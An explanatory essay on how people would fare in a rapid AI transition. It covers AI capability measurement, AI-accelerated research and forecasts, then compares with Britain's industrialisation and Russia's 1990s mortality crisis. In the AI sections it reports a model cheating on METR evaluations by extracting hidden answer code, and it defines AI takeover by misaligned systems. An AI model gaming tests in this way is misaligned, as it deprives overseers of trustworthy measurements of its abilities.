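# How humans fare during a rapid transition to advanced AI systems

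## What is being asked, and how fast the change is

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write software, solve hard mathematical problems and do part of the research used to build their successors. Some researchers expect them to go from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it within a few years. A rapid transition is a change of this kind that takes months or a few years, which is faster than laws and institutions usually change. The question is what happens to the people alive at the time.

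How people would fare in a rapid transition is a separate question from whether one will happen. Someone who doubts that it will can still ask how people would fare, much as an engineer asks how a bridge would behave in an earthquake. The question is also separate from how the distant future goes. A transition could kill a large part of humanity and still lead, centuries later, to a flourishing civilisation, or it could go well for everyone now living and lead to something dreadful for their descendants.

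### Four measures

The first question is whether people stay alive. For past upheavals, historians can count deaths above the number they would expect in normal times. For possible future events, forecasters can use expected fatalities, which is the average share of people who die across the possible outcomes, weighted by probability. A 10% chance that everyone dies and a 90% chance that nobody does gives expected fatalities of 10%. The certain death of one person in ten gives the same figure, although the two situations are very different.

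Livelihood is whether people can get food, housing and care, through a wage, property or a public payment. Treatment is how those with power over people, whether employers, officials or AI systems, behave towards them. Violence, coercion, deceit and neglect are all bad treatment. Say over one's future is whether people can still influence the decisions that shape their lives, by voting, bargaining, striking or leaving, and whether they can undo the decisions they regret.

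People can do well on some of these measures and badly on others. In an imaginary town, machines run the only factory. Every household receives a monthly payment worth twice its old wage, medical care is free, and there is no violence. The town does very well on survival, livelihood and treatment. But the factory's owner sets the payment, the residents have no vote on it, and a strike would be pointless because nobody needs their work. If the owner halves the payment next year, they can only ask him to reconsider.

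Debates about AI often blur these differences. In November 2026 Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" complained that some people use such phrases as a euphemism for extinction and others to mean something much milder. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who reproduced the exchange in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), distinguishes between when human decisions stop making a difference, when AI systems are visibly in charge, and when everyone is dead.

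### Basic terms

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor, rather than only answering questions. Misaligned AI pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. Examples range from a coding agent that cheats on a test to a system that works against its owners. Superintelligence is AI that is much better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

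In an AI takeover, misaligned AI systems seize effectively all power from humans. This definition does not specify what happens to people afterwards. In gradual disempowerment, humans could also lose their influence without any seizure of power, as the economy, culture and the state stop depending on them.

A transition is disorderly when several crises overlap and no government, company or group can steer the transition as a whole. A rapid transition can still be orderly. For example, a dictator who firmly controlled the best AI systems might keep order, but the people under him might still do badly on every measure except survival.

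### Why speed itself could hurt people

One argument that speed is itself a danger starts with growth rates. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) puts the growth of humanity's total research effort at about 4% a year. It estimates that the computing power available for running AI systems grows about 2.5-fold a year, and that the amount of AI work done with the same computing power grows about tenfold a year, so the AI "workforce" grows about 25-fold a year.

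AI research effort is growing 25-fold a year, and human research effort is growing 4%. AI's growth adds little to the total while AI does only a small share of the world's research. But if AI effort matched human effort, the total would grow thirteenfold in the next year, instead of by 4%. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that a century of technological progress would probably then fit into less than ten years, followed by explosive industrial growth. This conclusion assumes the trends hold until AI effort matches human effort. They also expect faster progress in mathematics and computer science than in fields where experiments are slow or expensive, such as drug development.

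One thought experiment illustrates the pace by compressing the years from 1925 to 2025 into a single decade. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test a bomb about 200 days later. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The Cuban Missile Crisis, in which the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war, lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that a 24-hour limit would have led to a course "quite different and filled with far more risks".

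If everything sped up equally, the speedup would make no difference. Rapid technological change causes trouble because people still think, talk and learn at the old pace, and institutions keep to their old schedules. To show this, MacAskill and Moorhouse offer another version of their thought experiment, in which technology advances as it really did after 1925 but every human being is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. They also cite the US Food and Drug Administration, which has to announce its advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead. Perhaps for that reason, it held a key meeting on Pfizer's COVID vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results.

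A worker may need years to retrain, a court may need months to hear a case, and voters can usually remove a government only every few years. If jobs, business practices and the balance of power change several times during those periods, each of these remedies comes too late for some people.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI advisers might do a good deal to close the gap, but that some of the hardest decisions will come before trustworthy superintelligent advice does, and that human brains and schedules will remain the bottleneck. They expect fast progress to bring large gains in health and wealth, and do not claim that it is worse than progress at the ordinary pace. Their argument that haste produces bad decisions is plausible, though Robert Kennedy's remark is one man's judgement of one crisis. A thought experiment also cannot show what happens to death rates or wages, which requires evidence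 from past upheavals.

### The measured pace

The best-known measure of AI progress is the 50% time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR pays skilled people to carry out software tasks and records how long they take. It then gives AI agents the same tasks and fits a curve relating the probability that an agent succeeds to the time people took. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human time, at which that probability is 50%.

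The term "time horizon" misleads people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent works unattended; agents usually finish several times faster than people do. A model with a two-hour horizon also can't necessarily do every two-hour job. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of around 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can mark them, whereas most paid work is messier.

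Within those limits, the growth is very fast. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that horizons now lengthen about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. They therefore double about every three and a half months, down from about seven and a half. The post's author expected the pace to drop again in 2026 or 2027.

It is hard to tell whether it has dropped, because METR no longer trusts its highest measurements. In May 2026, when METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it posted a notice that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A different problem arose in June, when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up, for instance by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR warned in its *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation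 of GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) that the model's horizon depends heavily on how one scores such attempts.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a further update that METR published on 20 November, includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but judgement lags, according to Newsroom America's summary of the results, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

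### Is the acceleration feeding itself?

A rapid transition becomes much more likely if AI speeds up the development of better AI, which then speeds up the next round. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. The strongest evidence for it so far comes from Anthropic, where METR staff spent eleven weeks in the autumn of 2026. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

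In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, works backwards from the doubling to estimate how much research labour has grown. She treats an AI system's capability as training compute (the processing power used to train it) multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate and capability advances twice as fast, the algorithms must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast. Improving algorithms takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises only with the square root of labour, so labour must have grown four- to ninefold. Because good ideas also get harder to find, she guesses that the boost to labour today is nearer tenfold. If each improvement keeps speeding up the researchers, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence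 within a year.

The calculation is only as reliable as the doubling it starts from, which is uncertain. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff report a speed-up of about twelvefold, but that figure comes from informal Slack polls, which METR considered very weak evidence. Outsiders also cannot check much of the evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what the researchers had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

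OpenAI's figures suggest a more modest change. On its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, the best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI, the research group that runs the index, puts the pace since late 2024 at 14 points a year. OpenAI's rate is about 17% higher, far less than double. Both rates come from the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

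AI companies also use agents in their own work. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI reports that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks its agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026. Success varied widely, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, and humans remain central. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam applies a stricter test, estimating how long a task can be if agents are to succeed four times out of five. He puts the limit at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in the agents' favour, and about nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's benchmark gave figures 33 and 41 times as long.

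Naam concedes that exponential growth closes such gaps. Even a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings, which would take a little over two years at one doubling every four months. His more serious point is that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly than this between June and October. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that rising spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration at Anthropic. METR is confident that faster growth in one input, training compute, does not explain much of it.

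AI is very probably speeding up AI research, though by how much is unclear. Nobody has yet shown an AI research loop that runs without people. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish reads METR's findings the same way in a reply that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He says AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, but the pace could rise further.

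### When it might happen

Forecasts have moved sharply earlier. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, now thinks that an AI able to take over AI research will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. Eli Lifland, one of its members, had previously expected this around 2030. The group's members see a 35 to 65% chance that an AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, sees a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster kills very large numbers of people or somebody overthrows the government.

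That is an outlier. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that even the people who worry most about AI usually think such extreme dangers are a few years away rather than a few months. Mowshowitz puts the chance of the AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, and would be surprised, but not shocked, to see nothing close to it by the end of 2028. If Naam is right about how agents perform on real work, all these dates are probably too early.

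The early forecasts also draw on one another. Cotra thanks Lifland and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo for comments on her calculation, and Lifland says METR's Anthropic report was the biggest single reason his group changed its mind. The group moved its date by three years mainly because of that one heavily redacted document, so the date could easily move again.

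## Britain's industrialisation: growth without higher wages

Economists compare AI with Britain's industrialisation, from about 1780 to 1850, more often than with any other past upheaval. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s and about 300 hours by 1795, according to Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*. Weaving machines followed a generation later. The country grew richer, but for decades most workers' pay did not buy much more than it had before, and some workers ended up far poorer than they had started.

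### The Engels' pause

The economic historian Robert Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, compared output per worker with the real wage, which is what a wage can buy. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46% and the real wage by only 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage by 123%. Allen called the first period Engels' pause after Friedrich Engels, whose book on the English working class in 1844, written just as the pause was ending, described industrialists getting rich while their workers stayed poor.

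According to Allen's figures, the gains went to the owners of capital. The profit rate rose from about 10% in the late 18th century to over 20% in the mid-19th, and labour's share of national income fell from about 60% to around half.

Allen attributes the stagnant wages to a shortage of capital. In his model, an invention has the same effect as adding workers, because it leaves less capital for each unit of work they can do. Firms could not easily make up for the shortage by using more labour and less capital. Allen estimates that if wages rose by 10% relative to the cost of capital, firms would use only about 2% more capital per worker. New towns also needed capital for housing and streets, whatever the level of wages. Because capital was scarce, its owners earned more on it, while wages stood still.

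The same profits eventually ended the squeeze. Surviving household budgets suggest that workers on average saved nothing, so Allen assumes that all investment came from property owners:

I = (0.196 × profit share + 0.138 × land-rent share) × Y

Capitalists invested about a fifth of their income, landlords about a seventh, and workers nothing. As profits grew, investment rose from about 6% of national income in 1760 to 11% in the 1830s. By mid-century there was enough capital to match the new technology, and from then on wages rose along with productivity.

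Allen fitted the model only to the income shares of 1770 and 1860, and it reproduced the timing of the changes in between. When he ran it without the population boom, the pause in wage growth disappeared. But population growth alone can't explain the pause, because the population grew just as fast after 1860, yet wages rose.

The model implies that wages had to stagnate for Britain to afford its machines. That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption about saving, and better-paid workers might have saved something too. Allen also had output estimates for only a handful of years, so the model's close fit is less impressive than it looks.

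### How long and how deep was the pause?

*Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) finds a smaller gap between the growth of output per worker and of wages. Newer data put the growth of output per worker between 1780 and 1840 at 38%, not 46%. The 12% rise in wages is the historian Charles Feinstein's estimate, while Allen's own index gives 18%. Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf estimate 35%, and Gregory Clark estimates 46.5%. If Clark is right, there was no gap over the period as a whole.

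Clark and Feinstein largely agree about money wages but disagree about prices, especially after the Napoleonic Wars ended in 1815. Clark estimates that real wages rose by 51% between 1815 and 1851, while Feinstein estimates 21% and Allen 25%.

Much of the argument over real wages has been about how much weight to give bread in the price index. Each item is weighted by its share of a family's spending, and Feinstein gave bread and flour about 30%. Clark at first gave them 18.5%, partly because he averaged in a figure of 12.5% from a political pamphlet of 1734. He later dropped the pamphlet, which brought his weight for bread close to Feinstein's, but he kept his food price series, which Allen also considers worse than the older ones. Acemoglu and Johnson side with Allen, and add that even on Clark's figures real wages hardly rose until well into the 1810s, and on the other figures not until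 the mid to late 1820s. The depth of the pause is therefore uncertain, but every series has at least a couple of decades with little improvement.

Crafts has two further objections. The first is that wages did well by past standards, given how fast the population was growing. Britain's population growth roughly tripled, to 1.13% a year between 1770 and 1820. He estimates that wages should have fallen by about a quarter, based on how they had responded to population before industrialisation, but they rose by 12%.

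Crafts also denies that capitalists gained at workers' expense. Allen measured wages against the prices of what workers bought. Crafts argues that calculating labour's share of national income requires measuring wages against the prices of what the country produced, which included a lot of ever-cheaper cotton cloth. On that basis labour's share rose slightly, from 56% in 1800 to 60% in 1860. Profits grew mainly at the expense of landowners, whose share fell from 22% in 1770 to under 9% in 1860.

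If Crafts is right, there is much less for Allen's mechanism to explain. The dispute matters less for how people fared at the time, which depended on what their pay could buy. Even by Crafts's estimate, that rose only 14% in the sixty years from 1770 to 1830. An index of individual wages also doesn't show the loss to families whose second income disappeared.

### Health in the industrial towns

Wage figures also don't measure the harm to people's health in the towns. Manchester's population quadrupled between 1801 and 1851, but the city did not have adequate sewers or clean water. Acemoglu and Johnson report that in parts of the city 33 privies served 7,095 people. Cholera and typhoid spread, tuberculosis was always present, and death rates in the fast-growing textile towns rose from the 1820s.

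William Farr, the government's statistician, calculated from deaths around 1841 that a newborn could expect to live 45 years in rural Surrey but only 26 in Liverpool. Army records suggest that men born around the 1840s were shorter than those born around 1820, a sign of poorer food or more childhood disease. This evidence is weaker than Farr's because the army measured only men who enlisted, and taller, healthier men may have found better jobs instead.

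Real wages were rising steadily by the late 1830s, but conditions in the cities continued to shorten workers' lives, and perhaps got worse, until at least the 1850s.

### The handloom weavers

National averages also obscure large differences in how people fared. Women who spun yarn at home were the first to lose their work. *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (Allen, 2017) describes how factory spinning left many farm labourers' families short of money because the wives had lost their earnings.

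Weavers, however, benefited from the spinning machines at first. Cheap yarn increased the demand for weavers, who turned it into cloth on handlooms in their cottages, often with their families' help. Their average pay rose from about 6 shillings a week in 1770 to 23 shillings in 1805. By 1830 it had fallen back to about 6 shillings, so a weaver who was 25 in 1805 was earning about a quarter as much at 50.

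A parliamentary committee of 1835 measured how much less food weavers could buy. A week's income spent entirely on flour, oatmeal, potatoes or meat would have bought an average of 281 pounds in 1797–1804 and 103 pounds in 1818–1825. The committee was hearing weavers' petitions for help, so its witnesses had reason to exaggerate, but others, including some with no sympathy for the weavers, described the same collapse.

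Allen argues that weavers' years of high pay helped to cause the bad years that followed. The first commercially successful power loom, patented in 1802, passed its shuttle across the cloth about 35 times a minute, while a good hand weaver managed 65. The loom was worth using mainly because weavers had become so expensive. If their pay relative to building labourers had stayed at its 1770s level, a power loom would have needed about 70 passes a minute to be worth using, a speed reached only around 1820. The higher cost of developing a faster machine might have put inventors off altogether.

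Allen's estimates show how the work passed to the machines:

| Year | Handloom weavers | Power looms | Cotton cloth woven by power |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1806 | 184,000 | hundreds | 0% |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 14,150 | 10% |
| 1835 | 188,000 | 108,894 | 71% |
| 1850 | 43,000 | 249,627 | 97% |

Handloom weavers' pay collapsed long before their jobs disappeared. Between 1806 and 1820 their money wages fell by more than half, while their numbers kept growing and power looms still wove only a tenth of the cloth. Machines therefore can't have been the only cause of this first fall. Weaving was easy to learn and cheap to start, so many people had taken it up in the good years. The power loom then prevented wages from recovering.

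Some weavers stayed in their trade because they hated the idea of the factory, where an employer set their hours and watched them work. There was also little other work. In 1820 power-loom factories employed only about 11,000 people, and their owners preferred women and children, who were cheaper and easier to control. Factory owners also informally agreed not to hire workers who had quit another local employer.

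### The state's response

The weavers first asked Parliament for help, but in 1808 it rejected a bill to give them a minimum wage. Three years later, stocking-makers in Nottinghamshire began smashing knitting frames in the name of an imaginary leader, Ned Ludd. Wool finishers in Yorkshire and weavers in Lancashire soon imitated these Luddites.

Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and the government sent about 12,000 soldiers to the affected counties. In January 1813 a special court at York had 17 men hanged, some for murder and others for attacking a mill or for robbery. The authorities also used force against peaceful protest. In August 1819 perhaps 60,000 people, many of them discontented weavers, gathered in Manchester to demand political reform. Cavalry charged the crowd and killed more than a dozen people in what became known as the Peterloo Massacre.

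Machine-breaking returned in the "Captain Swing" riots of 1830–32. Crafts cites evidence that farm labourers were reacting to threshing machines, which had destroyed their winter earnings. The authorities hanged 19 rioters and transported nearly 500 to Australia.

Fewer than one man in ten could vote before 1832. For much of this period the law also banned workers from bargaining together, while nobody enforced the equivalent ban on employers. People whose trades were dying therefore had almost no lawful way to influence what happened to them, and the state treated their illegal attempts as a threat to property.

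### What ended the stagnation

Acemoglu and Johnson explain the recovery in wages differently from Allen. They think machines that only replace workers do little for wages, and that pay rose once technology also created new work. Railways and heavy industry needed people for design, repair, maintenance and clerical jobs. Unions and wider voting rights then helped workers claim a share of the profits. In Loungani's summary of their argument, workers organised when people came to see that progress was impoverishing much of the population.

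The dates only partly fit this account. Real wages were growing steadily by the late 1830s, but most working men in the towns did not get the vote until 1867, and unions did not gain a secure legal position until the 1870s. These reforms can't have started the rise in wages, though they may well have kept it going. The new jobs came earlier than the reforms; Crafts reports that lower-middle-class families grew from 8.6% of all families in 1798 to 15.4% in 1846.

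The factory laws came early enough to help workers, but they improved workers' treatment more than their pay. An act of 1833 barred children under nine from most textile mills, and another in 1847 limited women and teenagers to ten hours of work a day. Neither capital accumulation nor new kinds of work would have brought in these limits by itself.

Some historians think luck mattered more to wages. War and bad harvests made food expensive early in the nineteenth century, and tariffs on imported grain kept it expensive until 1846. Cheap American grain arrived after 1870. Allen accepts that these events affected wages but thinks they were secondary, because his model reproduces both the stagnation and the recovery without them. Capital and new jobs probably explain most of the recovery in wages, and politics probably explains most of the improvement in how employers treated workers.

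### Acemoglu and Johnson's warning about AI

What an employer will pay depends on how much one more worker would add to output, and automation can lower that amount while raising average output per worker. Suppose a factory with 100 workers installs machines that let ten workers make the same amount. Output per worker has risen tenfold, but the factory may have no reason to hire an eleventh. Acemoglu and Johnson use this difference between average and marginal productivity to dispute what they call the "productivity bandwagon", the assumption many economists make that higher productivity sooner or later raises wages.

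Acemoglu and Johnson cite David Ricardo, one of the founders of economics, who told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he added a chapter to his main book admitting that he had changed his mind. Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' misery probably persuaded him, since he sat on a parliamentary committee on poverty at the time, but they have no direct proof. Joel Mokyr, a historian of the period, takes the chapter to mean that Ricardo still expected the demand for labour to recover in the long run.

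They conclude that workers will gain from AI if it creates new tasks for them and if workers have the power to claim a share of the gains. AI that mostly replaces and monitors people could do as much harm as the early factories, or more. They stress that companies and governments can choose which kind to build. Their colleagues at the MIT Stone Center (2026) made the same case in May 2026, again using the weavers as an example.

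Most critics have focused on the longer version of the argument in Acemoglu and Johnson's book *Power and Progress* (2023). Seabright (2024) finds the book inconsistent because they treat the promise of AI as overblown and a few pages later call AI "the mother of all inappropriate technologies". Their claim that the promise is overblown has held up poorly. Deirdre McCloskey, in a Cato Institute piece also titled *Power and Progress*, accuses them of using economic history uncritically, for example by condemning surveillance in early factories when every organisation watches its members. Gans, in *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?*, admires their argument about political institutions but rejects their view of AI. CEPR, a think tank in Washington, argues by contrast that they do not take the argument about power far enough, because the rich also rely on politics to secure their gains.

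Crafts's earlier work poses the more serious challenge. He thinks early industrialisation was too slow to be a precedent for a rapid, labour-saving shock. Steam added only about 0.02 percentage points a year to productivity growth between 1800 and 1830. This is a good reason not to predict future wages from British data, but it isn't reassuring about AI, since a faster shock could be worse.

### How far the comparison holds

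The biggest difference is that British employers still needed people. Cotton factories employed 90,000 people in 1806 and 331,000 in 1850, and there was no mass unemployment. In Allen's model, the pause in wage growth ends because new capital is of little use without labour. If AI and robots could run the factories by themselves, more capital would mean more AI and robots, and nothing in the model would push wages back up. Ricardo wrote in an 1821 letter that there would be no demand for labour if machines could do all of its work.

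The effect of speed is harder to judge. James Watt patented his steam engine in 1769, and steam had its greatest effect on productivity about a century later. The power loom spread quickly for its time, but it still took some 25 years to go from producing a tenth of cotton cloth to nearly all of it. A weaver's children could at least enter a different trade. AI could take over the work of several occupations within a few years, and workers would have to change trades in mid-career, perhaps more than once.

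Britain's pause in wage growth lasted as long as it did partly because the country invested around a tenth of its income, so it needed decades to build up enough capital. An economy that built up capital faster might get through a similar pause sooner, provided it still needed workers at the end.

People in today's democracies would also start from a much stronger position than the Luddites did. They can vote, join a union and usually claim some support if they lose their jobs. A strike works only while an employer needs the strikers, but votes and benefits depend less directly on demand for labour.

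## Russia after 1991: deaths in a disorderly transition

Russia changed its political and economic system within a few years, whereas Britain took several generations to industrialise. The deaths that followed in Russia were unintended, and were among the largest demographic shocks outside war or famine since the Second World War.

*The Gorbachev Anti-Alcohol Campaign and Russia's Mortality Crisis* (Bhattacharya, Gathmann and Miller, 2012) reports that Russia's death rate rose from 11 to almost 15.5 per thousand people between 1990 and 1994, and that men's life expectancy at birth fell by nearly seven years, to 57.6. Compared with 1989, about 224,000 more people died in 1992, 546,000 in 1993, 718,000 in 1994 and 620,000 in 1995. That makes 2.1 million extra deaths in four years, or about one for every 70 inhabitants.

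The total depends on the baseline. A campaign against alcohol had pushed deaths below their long-run trend in 1989, so comparing later deaths with the trend instead of with 1989 would give a smaller number. Other counts are much higher. *The effect of rapid privatisation on mortality in mono-industrial towns* (Azarova, Irdam and colleagues, 2017) cites an estimate of 4 million premature deaths in Russia between 1990 and 1995.

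According to *The burden of disease in Russia from 1980 to 2016*, the death rate among men aged 35 to 44 rose by 74% between 1989 and 1994, while infant mortality fell during the crisis. The paper did not find the pattern often seen in social turmoil, where infants and old people die first. Heart attacks, strokes, accidents, murders, suicides and alcohol poisoning all killed more people, while cancer deaths stayed level. *The association between alcohol use, alcohol use disorders and tuberculosis (TB)* reports that the tuberculosis death rate among men aged 20 to 64 was also 71% higher in 1993 than in 1987.

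Most of these causes are linked to heavy drinking. Alcohol poisoning accounted for less than 2% of deaths, but the rate of such deaths is a good indicator of how many people drink dangerously. Danilova, Shkolnikov and colleagues (2020), in *The changing relation between alcohol and life expectancy in Russia in 1965–2017*, compared yearly changes in this rate with yearly changes in life expectancy. For men between 1984 and 2003 the correlation was −0.95, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Each additional poisoning death per 100,000 men was associated with a loss of about seven weeks of life expectancy in the same year.

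Researchers largely agree that drink was the main immediate cause of the rise in deaths, but they disagree about why Russians began to drink so much more dangerously and how much the economic reforms were to blame.

### Did rapid privatisation kill people?

In *Mass privatisation and the post-communist mortality crisis*, Stuckler, King and McKee (2009) blamed the crisis on the speed at which governments privatised state-owned firms. They compared the death rates of men aged 15 to 59 in post-communist countries from 1989 to 2002. They counted a country as a mass privatiser if it transferred at least a quarter of its large state firms to private owners within two years by issuing vouchers to citizens and giving shares to insiders.

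After adjusting for changes in income, price reforms and other differences between countries, the study found that mass privatisation was associated with a 12.8% rise in men's death rates (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 17.7%). It was also associated with a 56% rise in male unemployment. Losing a job was especially serious because large Soviet employers had provided housing, clinics, canteens and child care as well as wages. Medical Xpress (2009) called this a "double whammy" for workers. Local governments usually inherited these services but had large deficits and could not maintain them.

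Two groups of economists soon attacked the finding. Earle and Gehlbach (2010), in *Did Mass Privatisation Really Increase Post-Communist Mortality?*, concentrated on the former Soviet Union, because Stuckler and his co-authors had found no link in central and eastern Europe. They made three changes to the analysis:

- They recoded the measure of mass privatisation, which did not match its published description.
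- They allowed a year or two for privatisation to affect deaths.
- They adjusted for each country's long-term trend in mortality.

Any one of these changes made the link much weaker, and any two removed it. With a two-year delay and the adjustment for trends, privatisation appeared to lower mortality. In a longer paper, *Mass Privatisation and the Post-Communist Mortality Crisis* (2010), Earle and Gehlbach also found no sign that privatisation had raised deaths in Russia's regions in the early 1990s, and little evidence that it had raised unemployment. Gerry, Mickiewicz and Nikoloski re-examined the same data in *Did Mass Privatisation really increase post-Communist male mortality?* (2010), found errors in it, and also concluded that the claim did not hold up.

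Danilova and her colleagues found that dangerous drinking shortens lives within the same year, which weakens the objection about delays. But the disputed result is still not firm, because it disappears after correcting one variable and adjusting for trends.

Azarova, Irdam and their colleagues, who included all three researchers who wrote the disputed study, then collected better evidence. They chose 20 towns in European Russia where one company dominated the economy. In ten, at least 90% of the company's shares had been privatized within two years, while in the other ten, less than half had. The researchers matched the towns on eight measures that might predict mortality, nearly all from 1991. Interviewers then asked almost 14,000 residents what had become of their parents, siblings and partners.

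Of the 12,086 men in the analysis, 1,190 died between 1992 and 1998. Men's death rates were 13% higher in the fast-privatising towns (95% confidence interval 1 to 26%), after adjusting for education, occupation, drinking and smoking. The two groups of towns had not differed between 1985 and 1991, and the researchers found no difference among relatives who had spent most of the 1990s living elsewhere. These results make it less likely that the fast-privatising towns were simply unhealthier places. The estimate for women was similar but too uncertain to distinguish from no effect.

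This is much stronger evidence than the comparison of countries, though relatives had to remember events from 20 years earlier, and the lower end of the interval is close to zero. The effect is also small compared with the whole crisis. *Geographical divides in male premature mortality in the CEE–FSU European region* puts the premature death rate of Russian men at 1,113 per 100,000 in 1990 and 1,875 in 1994, a rise of 68%. The towns that privatised slowly went through the same national upheaval, so the 13% measures only the added effect of faster privatisation.

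### Did the end of the anti-alcohol campaign kill them?

Bhattacharya, Gathmann and Miller have a different explanation. In 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, cut the state's production of alcohol, raised prices by about a quarter two years in a row, banned liquor stores from selling vodka before 2 p.m., and introduced heavy fines for drunkenness at work. Consumption, including moonshine, fell from 14.2 litres of pure alcohol per person in 1984 to 10.7 in 1987. The Communist Party ended the campaign in 1988, because people hated it and the state was losing revenue, but supply recovered slowly. By 1993 consumption was back at 14.5 litres.

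On this account, the campaign kept many heavy drinkers alive for a few extra years. When alcohol became plentiful again, some of them died, and the death rate returned to the upward path it had been on since the 1960s. Deaths should then have fallen most in the late 1980s, and risen most in the 1990s, in the regions that drank most before the campaign. The economists tested this in 77 regions with a model that amounts to:

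deaths per thousand = β × (region's drinking before the campaign) + region's usual level + national level that year

The model estimates a separate β for each year. In 1994 it was 0.34, so each extra litre drunk per head in a region before the campaign added 0.34 deaths per thousand to that region's predicted death rate. Multiplying by the median region's 14.38 litres gives 4.9 extra deaths per thousand, or about 719,000 in a country of 147 million. The same calculation for 1992 to 1995 gives 2.15 million extra deaths, slightly more than the actual increase. Adjusting for local income, employment and private manufacturing made little difference.

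The close match between the two totals is weaker evidence than it looks. The model compares regions, and its national term absorbs anything that affected all of them at once, such as hyperinflation. Turning differences between regions into a national death toll requires assuming that a region without drinkers would have had no crisis. The yearly figures also fit worse than the total. The calculation gives 99,000 extra deaths for 1992, less than half the real number, and 860,000 for 1995, when deaths had already begun to fall.

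Azarova, Scheiring and colleagues (2021), in *Did Alcohol Policy Really Cause the Postsocialist Mortality Crisis?*, reran the analysis and found that the result depended heavily on 18 eastern regions with a fifth of Russia's population. Elsewhere the predicted rebound appeared only in 1994 and 1995, but those were the worst years of the crisis. The team had also separated out the 18 regions partly because they influenced the result most, so the result was bound to be weaker without them.

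Their other test weakens the alcohol explanation more. It uses the actual fall in each region's drinking instead of the level of drinking before the campaign. Regions where drinking fell more had fewer deaths during the campaign, but not more deaths at the peak of the crisis. The explanation also fits poorly with Hungary, which had no such campaign, yet the death rate of men aged 35 to 39 there was 45% higher in 1994 than in 1988.

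The disputed explanations can be combined. Danilova and her colleagues describe how the state gave up its controls on alcohol almost overnight, and kiosks selling cheap spirits appeared across Russian cities, just as people were losing jobs, wages, savings and safety on the streets. A man who drinks because he has lost his job can drink more if vodka is cheap. Easy access to alcohol and the wider social collapse probably both contributed a great deal to the deaths, with a smaller contribution from the speed of privatisation.

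### Fast reform without a mortality crisis

Speed alone does not seem to explain Russia's deaths, because other countries reformed quickly without suffering as Russia did. Poland freed most prices almost overnight in 1990, and the Czech Republic used vouchers to transfer much of its state industry to the public within a few years. In both countries mortality declined fairly steadily through the 1990s, according to *Between 'Pioneers' of the Cardiovascular Revolution and Its 'Late Followers'*.

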